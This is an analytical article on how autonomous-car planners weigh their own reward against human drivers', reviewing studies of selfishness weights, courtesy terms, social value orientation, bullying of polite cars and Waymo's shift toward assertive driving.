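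R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H

The weight α is the *selfishness factor*. At α = 1 only the robot car's reward counts, and at α = 0 only the human driver's does. The planner searches as though it controlled both parties and replans after every step, as in the teammate model that Dragan's group used for puzzles, but here the designer chooses how to weight the two rewards.

Each car has five actions, so there are 25 combinations per step. A six-second plan in the simulation's 0.2-second steps would have 25³⁰ possible versions. The planner used one-second steps instead, which left 25⁶, or about 244 million. It skipped most of these by dropping any partial plan whose reward so far, plus the most the remaining steps could add, could not beat the best plan already found. The search usually finished within 0.2 seconds.

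### Six levels of selfishness

Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a driving licence. Each person drove 18 trials with a keyboard, viewing the road from above. Each trial used one of six values of α and a road of either 100 or 200 metres, chosen at random. The person's car started at 15 metres per second, a speed that would cover the short road in less than seven seconds. The other car's indicator showed which lane it was heading for. The researchers did not tell participants that software was driving that car.

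They recorded 325 trials. This is how often each car ran out of road before reaching its lane:

| α | Human driver failed | Robot car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both cars failed least often at α = 0.6, where the planner still counted the robot car's reward 1.5 times as much as the human driver's. The human driver's average reward was highest at α = 0.4. People merged fastest on average at α = 0.6, significantly faster than at α = 1 (p < 0.05).

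The robot car also did at least as well at α = 0.4 and 0.6 as at α = 1, in both reward and merge time. This is surprising because at α = 1 the planner optimises only the robot car's own reward. In one trial at α = 0.6, the person braked, so the robot car accelerated and merged in front. In another, the person sped up and the robot car merged behind without accelerating first.

The differences in failure rate are too small to be strong evidence. The percentages fit one robot failure in 47 trials at α = 0.6 and four in 60 at α = 1. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.38 for that difference. At α = 0.4, which the researchers had also labelled "fair" in advance, the robot car failed slightly more often than at α = 1.

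The result for people's merge times is firmer but also has problems. The researchers used an unpaired test, which treats every trial as if it came from a different person, although each participant drove many. They had named two levels as fair but report this test only for the one with the shortest merge times. On the other hand, merge times cover only successful trials, so a level with more failures loses more of its slowest attempts. This probably makes α = 1 look slightly better than it was.

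The robot car's merge times depended on α in a test of all six levels together (F(5,302) = 20.96, p < 0.0001). The poor performance at α = 0 could account for this result by itself, so the test does not establish that α = 0.6 beats α = 1. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 302 degrees of freedom imply 308 merge times, but the failure rates imply that the robot car reached its lane in only about 280 trials.

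After each trial, participants said whether the other car had been considerate of their goals and whether it had driven safely. Except at α = 0, fewer people called the car considerate as α rose. The safety answers showed no clear trend, although they were worst at α = 0.8. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people cannot judge safety well from a bird's-eye view. That detached view may also have affected how participants drove, and Siebinga and colleagues made the same criticism of the 2016 simulator.

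### Why the least selfish robot looked irrational

At α = 0, the robot car missed its lane in more than half of the trials, and participants rated it the *least* considerate of all. The joint reward is then just R_H, which does not depend on the robot car's lane as long as the cars do not collide. Many plans for the robot car therefore tie for the highest reward, and the planner picks one of them at random every time it replans.

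In one trial, the robot car steered towards its goal lane and then turned back. It kept drifting after the person had finished merging, though nothing blocked it. Anyone watching its indicator would have expected it to move over. People also missed their own lane most often in this condition, presumably because they could not tell where the robot was going.

Bansal and colleagues propose that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems rational. They may be right, but they did not ask participants about rationality, and most people would consider a car that wanders between lanes inconsiderate. The problem may be ties between plans that suit the human driver equally well, rather than the robot car's generosity. With any α above zero, however small, the planner would break those ties by picking a plan that also gets the robot car into its lane. At α = 0.2, the robot car's failure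 rate was already down to 10.3%.

The merging example has no ties at α = 0. The planner's best choice is a = 0, so the robot car stays in its lane until the road ends. That would look less erratic, but it would bring back the overcautious car that the 2016 method was supposed to replace.

Some evidence suggests that generosity can put people off for other reasons. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) compares small and large discounts offered by a person or a robot. It reports that people suspect hidden costs when autonomous agents make unreasonably generous offers, and that the more they suspected, the less they trusted whoever made the offer. A driver might likewise wonder why a car with a clear road ahead keeps holding back. Random steering explains the lane-swapping result better, though, because participants did not know that the other driver was a machine.

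### Is α = 1 the same as the 2016 planner?

Bansal and colleagues used their own planner with α = 1 as the selfish baseline instead of running the nested optimisation. They argued that both would choose the same plan in this task.

The argument works if the modelled driver can affect the robot car's reward only by colliding with the car, and avoids collisions whenever possible. Each robot plan then gets the same score from both planners, so they choose the same plan unless several tie for best.

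The paper's numbers support the assumption about crashes. Over six steps, a driver who collides once scores at most −5, while one who never collides or reaches the goal lane scores 0.

This check counts the reward once per one-second planning step, as the published algorithm appears to do. If the planner instead counted it every 0.2 seconds, a six-second plan could include one −10 and still earn up to 29 points from its other steps. The check would then be inconclusive unless a collision also ended the plan.

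The equivalence breaks down in the merging example, where danger comes in degrees. The joint reward there works out as

R_J = αa − (a − b)² − (1 − α)b²

and the best pair of plans is

a = α(2 − α) / (2(1 − α)), b = α / (2(1 − α))

Both numbers grow without limit as α approaches 1, so there is no best plan at α = 1. The nested planner, in contrast, stops at a = 2.

The next table compares the braking the joint planner predicts with the braking a driver who follows R_H would choose. The rewards are those the two parties would actually get.

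| Planner | Cut-in a | Predicted braking | Actual braking | Robot car's reward | Human driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, α = 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Joint, α = 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.77 | −0.55 |
| Joint, α = 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.96 | −2.88 |
| Joint, α = 0.9 | 4.95 | 4.5 | 2.48 | −1.18 | −12.25 |
| Nested, selfish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The robot car's own reward rises with α up to a point, then falls sharply. The example therefore reproduces the study's surprising result that a robot car with a less selfish planner can do better for itself. The joint planner does badly at high α because it assumes braking that doesn't happen. The benefits of being considerate have little to do with it, since the selfish nested planner gets 1, the most that any cut-in can earn from this driver.

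Raising α makes the planner give less weight to the human driver's goal and predict more help from that driver. Both change between α = 0.6 and α = 1, so comparing the two settings cannot isolate the effect of a selfish objective.

Bansal and colleagues blame the planner's assumption, at α = 1, that the human is working towards the robot car's goal instead of their own. People do not do that, so the robot car probably has to keep changing its plan. This explanation is plausible for the stand-in, but the nested planner predicts that the driver will head for their own lane and merely keep out of the robot car's way.

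If the equivalence holds in the lane-swapping task, a nested planner with the same simple reward would have steered the car the same way and got the same results. Its mistake would have been to assume that people know the robot car's plan and will always make room for it. The study is therefore indirect evidence about nested planning with that reward. It is much weaker evidence about Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which used a graded penalty for closeness and a driver model learned from recordings.

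The stand-in, a joint planner with α = 1, could not have produced the best-known manoeuvre from 2016. When Sadigh and colleagues penalised the human driver's speed, the nested planner had the robot car merge in front, because nothing else would make the modelled driver slow down. The joint planner would predict that the driver slows down unprompted to suit the robot car, so it would not make the car merge.

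### When the person is selfish too

Later experiments varied the person's behaviour as well as the car's. In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, 11 people used a keyboard to drive more than 1,400 short runs. In some runs they had to change lanes next to an automated car, and in others they had to let it change lanes. Before each run, they were asked to drive either considerately or "as if in a rush". The car followed fixed rules, either aggressive or passive. For example, when the person tried to move in front of it, the aggressive version accelerated to block the gap and the passive version slowed down.

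People who had been asked to be considerate let the car go first, whether it was passive or aggressive. People who had been asked to act rushed got ahead of the passive car and crashed into the aggressive one. Aggression therefore gained the car nothing in this experiment. Real drivers in a hurry would presumably back down more often than people who were playing a part and risked nothing.

In a follow-up, the same people heard before each run that the car would be more or less aggressive than they had been, or more or less passive. It was really the passive version every time. They merged behind it when they believed it was the more aggressive driver and ahead of it when they believed the opposite. A reputation for aggression may thus get a car what aggressive driving did not, at least until people find out how it really drives. (Each person had only four of these runs.)

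A small pilot with simulated robot arms also suggests that people adjust to a selfish machine. Bansal and colleagues had six people steer one arm with a gamepad while one of three planners controlled a second arm. One planner was selfish, one was defensive, and the third, the team's own, adapted to the equilibrium the person chose. The pair took 36.2% longer to finish with the defensive planner than with the selfish one, although people finished their own part fastest with the defensive planner.

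The adaptive version caused the most near-collisions, although the researchers had expected it to cause fewer than the selfish one, as it had with simulated people. The selfish and defensive versions caused similarly few. Near-collisions with those two became rarer over the trials, probably because people learned what to expect. With the selfish arm, they may have learned to wait, which was the easy option because the arm could move faster than a person could steer. With six participants, the researchers ran no significance tests.

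If that explanation is right, the number of near-collisions is a poor measure of how considerate a robot is, because people can keep it low by doing all the yielding.

### Being easy to read

A selfish robot can also benefit from being predictable. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied a leader that repeats a fixed strategy, such as stopping for pedestrians a certain share of the time. In a standard leader-follower game, the follower knows that share. Here the follower has to estimate it from past encounters, which takes longer when the strategy is more random. If the leader always does the same thing, the follower can learn its strategy from one encounter.

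Karabag and colleagues then had people encounter an automated car in a driving simulator. The car earned a higher return with less random strategies, even though these would have done worse against followers who already knew the strategy. The car's objective was its own return, so even a selfish designer can have reason to make a car easier for others to deal with.

This appears to conflict with the earlier finding by Sagheb and colleagues that a drone kept more of its influence by being unpredictable. The findings can both hold if the effect of predictability depends on what people learn about the robot. Being predictable helps a car that people recognise as assertive, but hurts one that always backs off in the end.

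Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tried to get the influence without the loss of trust. Their planner estimates how defensive the human driver believes the robot car to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds a cost to its objective:

C = βC_infl + (1 − β)C_trust

The influence cost C_infl is high when the driver thinks the car will give way easily, and the trust cost C_trust is high when the car behaves erratically. Only the influence cost counts at β = 1, and only the trust cost counts at β = 0.

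In a user study of repeated merges, people trusted this planner significantly more than planners that optimised only influence, and it merged about as well as those did. Planners that optimised only trust did worse at merging. Mun and colleagues also ran this planner on real vehicles, where the robot car merged ten times in a row and the human driver kept yielding.

That result resembles the lane-swapping study's, in that an intermediate setting beat the extreme. But Mun and colleagues traded influence against trust, which differs from how well the human driver fares. A driver may come to trust a car that cuts in front of them the same way every morning and still lose a place in the queue each time.

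### What people notice in a merge

Some of what people count as considerate depends more on how a car merges than on who goes first. Goto and Eder (2023), in *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?*, put 25 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator, in slow traffic with ten metres between cars. A scripted car in the next lane signalled, adjusted its position and merged if the driver made room. Before merging, it sometimes had to brake, at either 0.5 or 2 metres per second squared, to drop back from the car in front of it.

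Drivers rated the gentle version as more cooperative (p = 0.005) and more trustworthy (p = 0.013). But trust fell significantly when the car braked gently and waited three seconds after signalling instead of one. The car had to give up and merge behind more often when it had lined up close to the participant's car than when it had lined up near the one ahead.

A car can therefore be both gentle and prompt. This may also help explain the ratings at α = 0, since a car that signals and then hesitates does badly on the same count. Unlike the robot car in the lane-swapping study, this car had no planner or reward, so the experiment cannot show which objective would make a car drive this way.

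Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such an objective in *TGLD*. Their planner's reward includes a bonus for being predictable and for disturbing other drivers as little as possible. They tested it with 18 aggressive and 18 defensive drivers in a surround-screen simulator. Merges with drivers who reported high trust were generally smoother and left more room. But drivers filled in the trust questionnaire after the merge, so the smooth merges may have caused the trust rather than resulted from it.

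Pan and colleagues tested the same planner with all 36 drivers. They used separate simulations to compare it with a version that ignored trust, and there the original planner drove faster on average (p < 0.001) and less jerkily (p = 0.002). Sun and colleagues also used simulation to compare a selfish car with a courteous one. The selfish car accelerated into a small gap and made the human driver brake, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind.

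The survey in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) showed people videos of two planners, an ordinary one and one designed to fit in socially, in four traffic situations. Most of its eleven questions asked participants to imagine being a passenger and rate whether they would feel safe, be annoyed by the car's behaviour or worry about what other drivers thought of them. Only a few asked them to take the view of another driver, the person a selfish merge inconveniences.

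## How can the robot's objective take other drivers into account?

A designer can make the robot take other drivers into account by changing how the planner scores plans, without changing how it predicts the human driver's behaviour. The planner already predicts how the driver will fare under each plan, so the new objective requires little extra computation or code. The designer still has to decide how much the driver's outcome should count and what to compare it with.

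### Adding the human driver's reward

The most direct change is to maximise R_R + λR_H instead of R_R, where λ is the weight on the human driver's reward. The driver still responds to R_H alone, so in the merging example b is still a/2 and the planner maximises

a − a²/4 − λa²/2

This is highest at a = 2/(1 + 2λ).

| Weight λ | Cut-in a | Robot car's reward | Human driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
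| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.97 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.005 |

At λ = 1, the robot car's reward is 4/9 lower than under the selfish plan, and the human driver's is 16/9 higher. A weight of only 0.1 lowers the robot car's reward by 0.03 and raises the driver's by 0.61. This happens because the robot car's reward is nearly flat around its selfish best plan, so backing off slightly barely reduces it, while the driver's reward is still changing steeply there. The same is true of any smooth rewards, as long as the selfish plan isn't up against a limit and a small concession would help the driver. That is a good argument for giving the driver at least some weight.

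This does not support using a large λ, because at λ = 1.5 and above the robot car cuts in no further than the obstacle planner did, and at λ = 10 it barely leaves its lane.

The gradient needs only one more term, λ ∂R_H/∂u_R. The term for how the driver's response changes R_H vanishes because the driver is already at a best response, where the slope of R_H with respect to the driver's own commands is zero.

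(The selfishness factor α in the lane-swapping study splits the weight in the same proportions when λ = (1 − α)/α, but that planner searched as though it controlled both cars.)

### Charging only for added inconvenience

Sun and colleagues considered adding the human driver's whole cost and decided against it. The robot car would then pay for costs it had not caused, such as a slow lorry in front of the driver, and they feared that this would make it too conservative. Their *courtesy term* charges the robot car only for making things worse:

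C_R = C_self + λ_c · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self is the robot car's ordinary cost, and C_H is the human driver's cost under the plan. C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative scenario, and λ_c is the weight on courtesy. The objective does not reward the robot car for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

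Subtracting C_alt does not change which plan scores best, because C_alt is the same for every plan the robot car considers. This weakens the worry about costs the car did not cause. The courtesy term differs from plain weighting only when the car could leave the driver better off than in the alternative. In that case, only plain weighting gives the car a reason to keep helping.

Sun and colleagues try three alternatives:

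- **Robot car absent:** the driver has the road without it.
- **Robot car fully helpful:** it does whatever would lower the driver's cost most.
- **Robot car carrying on:** it repeats its last command, and the driver makes the best of that.

No plan can be better for the driver than the fully helpful alternative, so a planner that uses it makes the same choices as it would with plain weighting. In an ordinary lane change, the driver would have continued undisturbed under all three alternatives, so they all give the same result. The same is true in the merging example, where C_alt = 0.

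The baselines lead to different behaviour when a human driver wants to turn right at a junction and the robot car is approaching from the left, going straight on. If the robot car were absent or fully helpful, the driver would turn at once. Compared with either baseline, making the driver wait is a large inconvenience, so the courteous car slows down and lets the driver go first. If the baseline is instead that the robot car simply carries on, the driver would have to slow down anyway. Going first then adds no inconvenience, and braking would only make the robot car do worse on its own objective, so the courteous car goes first.

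Most people would probably settle this by asking who has right of way, which none of the alternatives takes into account.

Another weakness of the carrying-on alternative is that the courtesy term doesn't reward the car for retreating. Suppose the robot car in the merging example is already at a = 1, and the alternative is that it stays there. With plain weighting and λ = 1, it would pull back to 2/3, but with the courtesy term it stays at 1. Sun and colleagues define this alternative by the car's last command, so the term might not penalise a car that is already drifting over the line for drifting further.

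### Courtesy in simulation and in recorded traffic

Sun and colleagues simulated roads and cars at one-tenth scale, with a planner that looked one second ahead. In one lane change, both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, equivalent to 8.5 metres per second at full size. The selfish car merged into a small gap in front of the human driver, who had to brake. With a moderate λ_c, the robot car left a larger gap and the driver did not have to brake hard. With a high λ_c, it left enough room for the driver to maintain speed. The courteous car described earlier, which merged behind the driver, came from a second run in which both cars started at 0.9 metres per second.

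At a junction, the selfish car turned left straight away and made an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle until the driver had passed.

In the oddest result, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane on a two-way road, a human driver was approaching in the other lane, and a third vehicle was behind the robot car. When the courtesy weight λ_c was high enough, the robot car backed up to stop the vehicle behind from pulling out, let the human driver pass, and then went round the obstacle. Sun and colleagues call this truly collaborative, but admit that it may not be practical on a real road. The robot car was courteous only to the human driver, and it held up the vehicle behind.

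They also tested whether people drive as though their own objectives included a courtesy term. They took 153 lane changes to the left from recordings of Interstate 80 in California and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit two models to 100 of them, one with ordinary features such as speed, comfort and safety, and one with courtesy added. On the other 53, the model with courtesy produced paths significantly closer to the drivers' actual paths and left more space for the driver behind.

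The test on separate lane changes matters because an extra feature almost always improves the fit to the training data. However, the test does not establish that the drivers were being courteous, because someone who leaves a wide gap to avoid being hit from behind looks the same in a recording as someone who does it out of consideration.

The learned weights were also unstable. When Sun and colleagues added a courtesy term, the weight on speed fell about a hundredfold and the weight on jerky acceleration rose by about the same factor. Together, the weights may predict lane changes well, but I would not read any single weight as a measure of how much drivers care about that feature.

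### The search method matters too

Sun and colleagues improve the robot car's plan while holding the human driver's fixed, then update the driver's plan while holding the robot car's fixed, and repeat. In the merging example, this alternation settles at a = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, it gives the simultaneous-play answer, a = 1, while the nested planner gives a = 2. With λ = 1, it gives a = 1/2, while the nested planner gives a = 2/3.

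Because the planner holds the driver's braking fixed, it cannot take into account that a deeper cut-in makes the driver brake harder, so it neither exploits that braking nor counts the harm to the driver. A selfish car that plans this way is as restrained as a nested planner with λ = 1/2, so the selfish cars in these simulations may be milder than the 2016 planner would have been. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) instead uses a leader-follower game in which the robot car is the leader, and includes a courtesy factor for the driver behind it.

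Alternation can even cancel the robot's consideration for the other driver. Buckman (2023), in *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments*, proves this for two cars whose rewards have no shared term, such as a penalty for being close together. Each car treats the other's plan as fixed, so the other's reward is a constant in its calculation, and the weight on that constant doesn't affect which plan it chooses. In the merging example, the rewards share a danger term, so some of the consideration remains.

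In Buckman's remedy, each car plans in the early rounds as though it could also control a few of the cars behind it. In the last round, it chooses only its own plan. The early rounds guide the search towards cooperative solutions, such as moving over to let someone past, that ordinary alternation would miss.

### Estimating how considerate people are

A planner can also estimate how much weight a human driver gives to others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, which describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and another person. They write it as an angle φ and assume that a driver maximises

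cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, counts both rewards equally, and an altruistic one, at 90°, counts only the other driver's. A competitive driver, at −45°, wants more reward than the other driver. In psychologists' studies, roughly half of people are prosocial and 40% egoistic. For angles φ between −90° and 90°, dividing the objective by cos φ gives the earlier weighting, with λ = tan φ.

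To estimate a driver's angle, the software predicts a path for each of several candidate angles and finds the one that best matches what the driver has done so far. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline predicted each driver separately and treated the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. This is how the squared error in predicted position compared:

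| Prediction method | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no interaction | 1.0 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game with continually updated angles | 0.753 |

Most of the 25% reduction in error came from modelling drivers as caring about one another to different degrees. Treating the merge as a game reduced the error by only 5%.

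The angle, though, probably reflects a driver's situation at least as much as their character. In one merge, the driver in the main lane started out egoistic, became more prosocial within a few seconds while dropping back to open a gap, and turned egoistic again once the other car was in. Merging drivers were also significantly more competitive than the others (p < 0.002), and nearly everyone has to merge sometimes, so the difference is probably not just one of character.

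*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two further problems. A single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's outcome, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own. Drivers also usually don't know where others are trying to go, so they can realistically be considerate only about things they can infer, such as safety and comfort.

A better estimate of the driver's angle does not add the driver's reward to the robot car's objective. In the merging example, a prosocial driver maximises R_R + R_H and brakes by 2a/3 instead of a/2. A selfish planner that modelled this response correctly would choose a = 4.5 and leave the driver with R_H = −11.25, compared with −2 for an egoistic driver. If the robot car also maximised R_R + R_H, it would choose a = 3/4, and the driver's R_H would be −0.31.

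In Buckman's simulations, an ambulance that counted only its own reward travelled further through dense traffic on a two-lane road when the other drivers were considerate. In 38 seconds it covered 473 metres on average when they were egoistic, and 506 metres when they weighted its reward equally with their own. Other drivers have good reason to help an ambulance, but the same planner would also work for an ordinary car.

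Other planners adjust to drivers without using an angle. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, 2025) describes a planner that estimates the driving style of main-road drivers from their reactions. It then updates a reward that balances their benefits against the merging car's. Liu reports better efficiency, comfort and safety for both the merging car and the main-road drivers than with earlier planners.

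### Who sets the weight, and in what units?

Sun and colleagues say that the weight λ_c is difficult to set. Designers could learn it from human drivers, but people may not drive the way we want robot cars to. They suggest a higher weight than people use, particularly when the car has no passengers. Schwarting and colleagues think a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also mention letting the user choose, or making the car more competitive when it merges. A user in a hurry has a reason to choose a low weight, and the drivers this would disadvantage have no say in the choice.

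Even an agreed value of λ, the weight on the driver's reward R_H, means little unless R_H and the robot's own reward are on comparable scales. Doubling every weight in R_H doesn't change the driver's predicted braking, but it has the same effect on the robot car as doubling λ.

Inverse reinforcement learning sets the size of the learned weights according to how consistently a driver brakes, which has little to do with fairness. If the braking in the merging example varied twice as much around the same average, each weight would fall from 1 to 1/4, and a planner with λ = 1 would choose a = 4/3 instead of 2/3. It would cut in twice as deeply on the more erratic driver, though nothing suggests that this driver minds it any less.

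One way to avoid this problem is to measure everyone's outcome in the same physical unit. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses expected collision severity. Its planner calculates this risk from each road user's point of view, because a cyclist is more vulnerable in a collision than a driver, and people cannot predict what a car in their blind spot will do.

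One study compared an egoistic planner, an altruistic one and a "collective" one, which averaged the risk to its own car and the risk to others, in 683 simulated scenarios. The collective planner accepted 7.5–8.7% more risk for its own car than the egoistic one and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. It still accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict the car well, but merged behind when they could not. The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, so the results do not show what happens when a planner that accounts for others' risk also relies on them to brake.

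A mistaken estimate of R_H is a problem for any of these objectives, but a considerate planner may be less vulnerable to it. If the driver minds braking three times as much as the planner assumes, the selfish plan, a = 2, gives the driver a reward of −3 and the robot car −0.25. A considerate planner with λ = 1 and the same mistaken estimate chooses a = 2/3, which gives the driver −0.33 and the robot car 0.42. The shallower cut-in relies less on the driver's response, so a wrong prediction does less damage.

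### More than one driver to consider

Sun and colleagues studied courtesy towards only one person, and acknowledge that it is difficult to be courteous to everyone. With more people, how far the robot car cuts in depends heavily on whom the designer includes. If five drivers in the merging example each lost as much as the first, a planner that added up their rewards with λ = 1 would cut in by only 0.18. If it also counted four cars waiting behind the robot car, each gaining as much as the robot car does, it would cut in by 2/3 again.

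Researchers who study route choice have a version that includes everyone. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), each robot car's reward is

r = −e − βm

where e is its own travel time and m is the total time it adds to all other vehicles' journeys, compared with a simulation without it. This is close to the robot-absent version of the courtesy term, except that a car also gets credit for speeding others up. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) combines a similar measure of added delay with a social value orientation angle, for cars that share a bottleneck.

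Adding altruistic cars can lower the total cost of travel, raise it or leave it unchanged, and *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives conditions for each outcome. Human drivers choose their own routes in response to the altruistic cars, which may cancel the intended benefit.

### Too much yielding

The purely altruistic planner had the worst total risk in Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, because it put so much of it on its own car. Two very considerate drivers can also get stuck. In lane-change simulations from *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, two cars that agreed on who would go first finished in about five or six seconds on average. When each tried to let the other go first, they failed to finish within the ten-second limit.

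The same paper proposes a remedy called *augmented altruism*, in which each driver takes into account that the other is considerate too. Suppose both give a weight q to the other's outcome and 1 − q to their own. If each counts the other's *considerate* reward V instead of the other's selfish reward R, then

V₁ = (1 − q)R₁ + qV₂ and V₂ = (1 − q)R₂ + qV₁

For q below 1, augmented altruism gives driver 1 the objective V₁ = (R₁ + qR₂)/(1 + q). At q = 0.9, a driver's own reward gets 53% of the weight, compared with 10% under simple altruism. Each driver recognises that the other also wants them to make progress, so they are less likely to both wait.

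A designer can also replace the weight with a limit. Wang (2026), in *CARVE*, starts with a manoeuvre that a safety rule has vetoed, such as a merge into a gap that is slightly too small. The software looks for small changes by the robot car or by others that would make it acceptable. It may ask another driver to slow down by no more than

B = β · α_max

where α_max is the most that driver could slow down in five seconds. The factor β is 0 for a driver with right of way, 0.5 if neither has priority, and 0.8 for a driver who ought to yield. If a driver could lose 10 metres per second in that time, the limits would be 0, 5 and 8. The robot car does not assume that anyone will comply, and it prepares a fallback where one exists.

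Wang tested this on 589 recorded encounters in which the safety rule had vetoed the robot car's first plan. Changing only the robot car's actions produced an acceptable plan in 211 encounters, and allowing requests to other drivers raised that to 581. None of the requests went to a driver with priority, but 14 did when Wang removed the right-of-way factor. The recorded drivers could not respond, so the test shows which requests the rule would permit but not whether drivers would comply.

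This avoids comparing different people's rewards, and it accounts for right of way, which the courtesy term leaves out. But drivers already in a lane often have priority over someone merging into it. If that lane is full, a robot car that isn't allowed to make them give way could end up waiting at the end of its own lane, like a car using one of the older planners.

### Drivers who exploit a polite car

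People may learn that a considerate car always gives way, and start pushing in front of it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2019) tested this with an online game in which a person and a robot car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer to the bridge had right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

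For 18 participants, the robot car always backed off the bridge if they drove onto it. For the other 37, it followed the right-of-way rules until a participant forced it back, then punished them in the next round by driving onto the bridge first and crossing so slowly that they could earn no more than about two cents. If the participant respected its right of way in that round, it went back to cooperating. It also sounded its horn when a participant forced it back and throughout each punishment round.

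About 15% of each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 in the always-yielding group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the punishment group (p = 0.0016). One participant in the always-yielding group said, "I just did whatever was in my own best interests". Only 32% of that group thought their driving had been fair, compared with 73% of the punishment group.

Punishment discouraged bullying, though more than half of the bullies tried it again. Cooper and colleagues did not test the horn separately, so it may have contributed. On a real road, the robot car would rarely meet the same driver again a minute later, and blocking a bridge for 18 seconds would delay everyone behind that driver. A fleet could share records of who had bullied its cars, but that would raise questions about surveillance and mistaken identity.

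The punishment was milder than blocking the bridge indefinitely, which was the worst the car could have done. A selfish leader-follower planner would not have been fair either. Cooper and colleagues calculated that its best strategy in this game was to take the bridge first every time, whoever had right of way.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried a different deterrent, a small chance that the vehicle will not yield. Every half-second during a conflict, their vehicle chose between full and half speed at random, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model. They tested it with 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. The pedestrian went first in 57% of conflicts and the vehicle in 43%, so it did not freeze. (The study had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison.)

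The threat was not very frightening, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a person on board could stop it. Three participants forced emergency stops and said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing that person. Overall, pedestrians behaved as though a collision would be about as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle come too close, which might deter them without any real danger of a crash.

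Giving weight to other drivers does not in itself make a car easier to exploit. In the merging example, a driver who refuses to brake for the selfish car gains on average if the car backs off more than 53% of the time. With λ = 1, the car would back off to a = 1/4, and refusing would raise the driver's reward only from −0.22 to −0.06, or lower it to −0.44 if the car carried on. The driver then gains on average only if the car backs off more than 58% of the time. Drivers can bully any car that reliably backs off, including a selfish car that brakes for anyone who refuses to yield.

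## Is self-serving driving seen in driverless cars on public roads?

Some driverless cars on public roads have become more assertive, and at least one company made its cars more assertive on purpose. It is much harder to tell whether any of them is selfish in the sense used here, because that depends on what the car's software scores, which companies rarely publish.

### Robotaxis that take their turn

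Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was known in San Francisco for its very polite cars. In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go first. By December 2025, a Waymo that reached the stop first was more likely to go. The change had begun by June, when SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars that started rolling at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had fully crossed.

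Some of the newer behaviour is less defensible. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. They could not ticket a car with no driver under the law at the time, which California was about to change. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often such things happen.

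Waymo has given two reasons for the change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco. David Margines, another product director, argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what people expect. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is consistent with Karabag and colleagues' results on predictable cars.

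Waymo denies that it set out to break traffic rules, but Ludwick points out that the rules can conflict. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line to get round it. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published after a power cut in San Francisco that December, Waymo also announced an update to help its cars cross junctions with dead traffic lights "more decisively".

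Whether this harms other drivers depends on what it is compared with. A Waymo that takes its proper turn delays the next driver by a few seconds compared with the old, deferential Waymo, but that driver had no right to go first. If the account is accurate, the car that set off out of turn took a turn that belonged to another driver.

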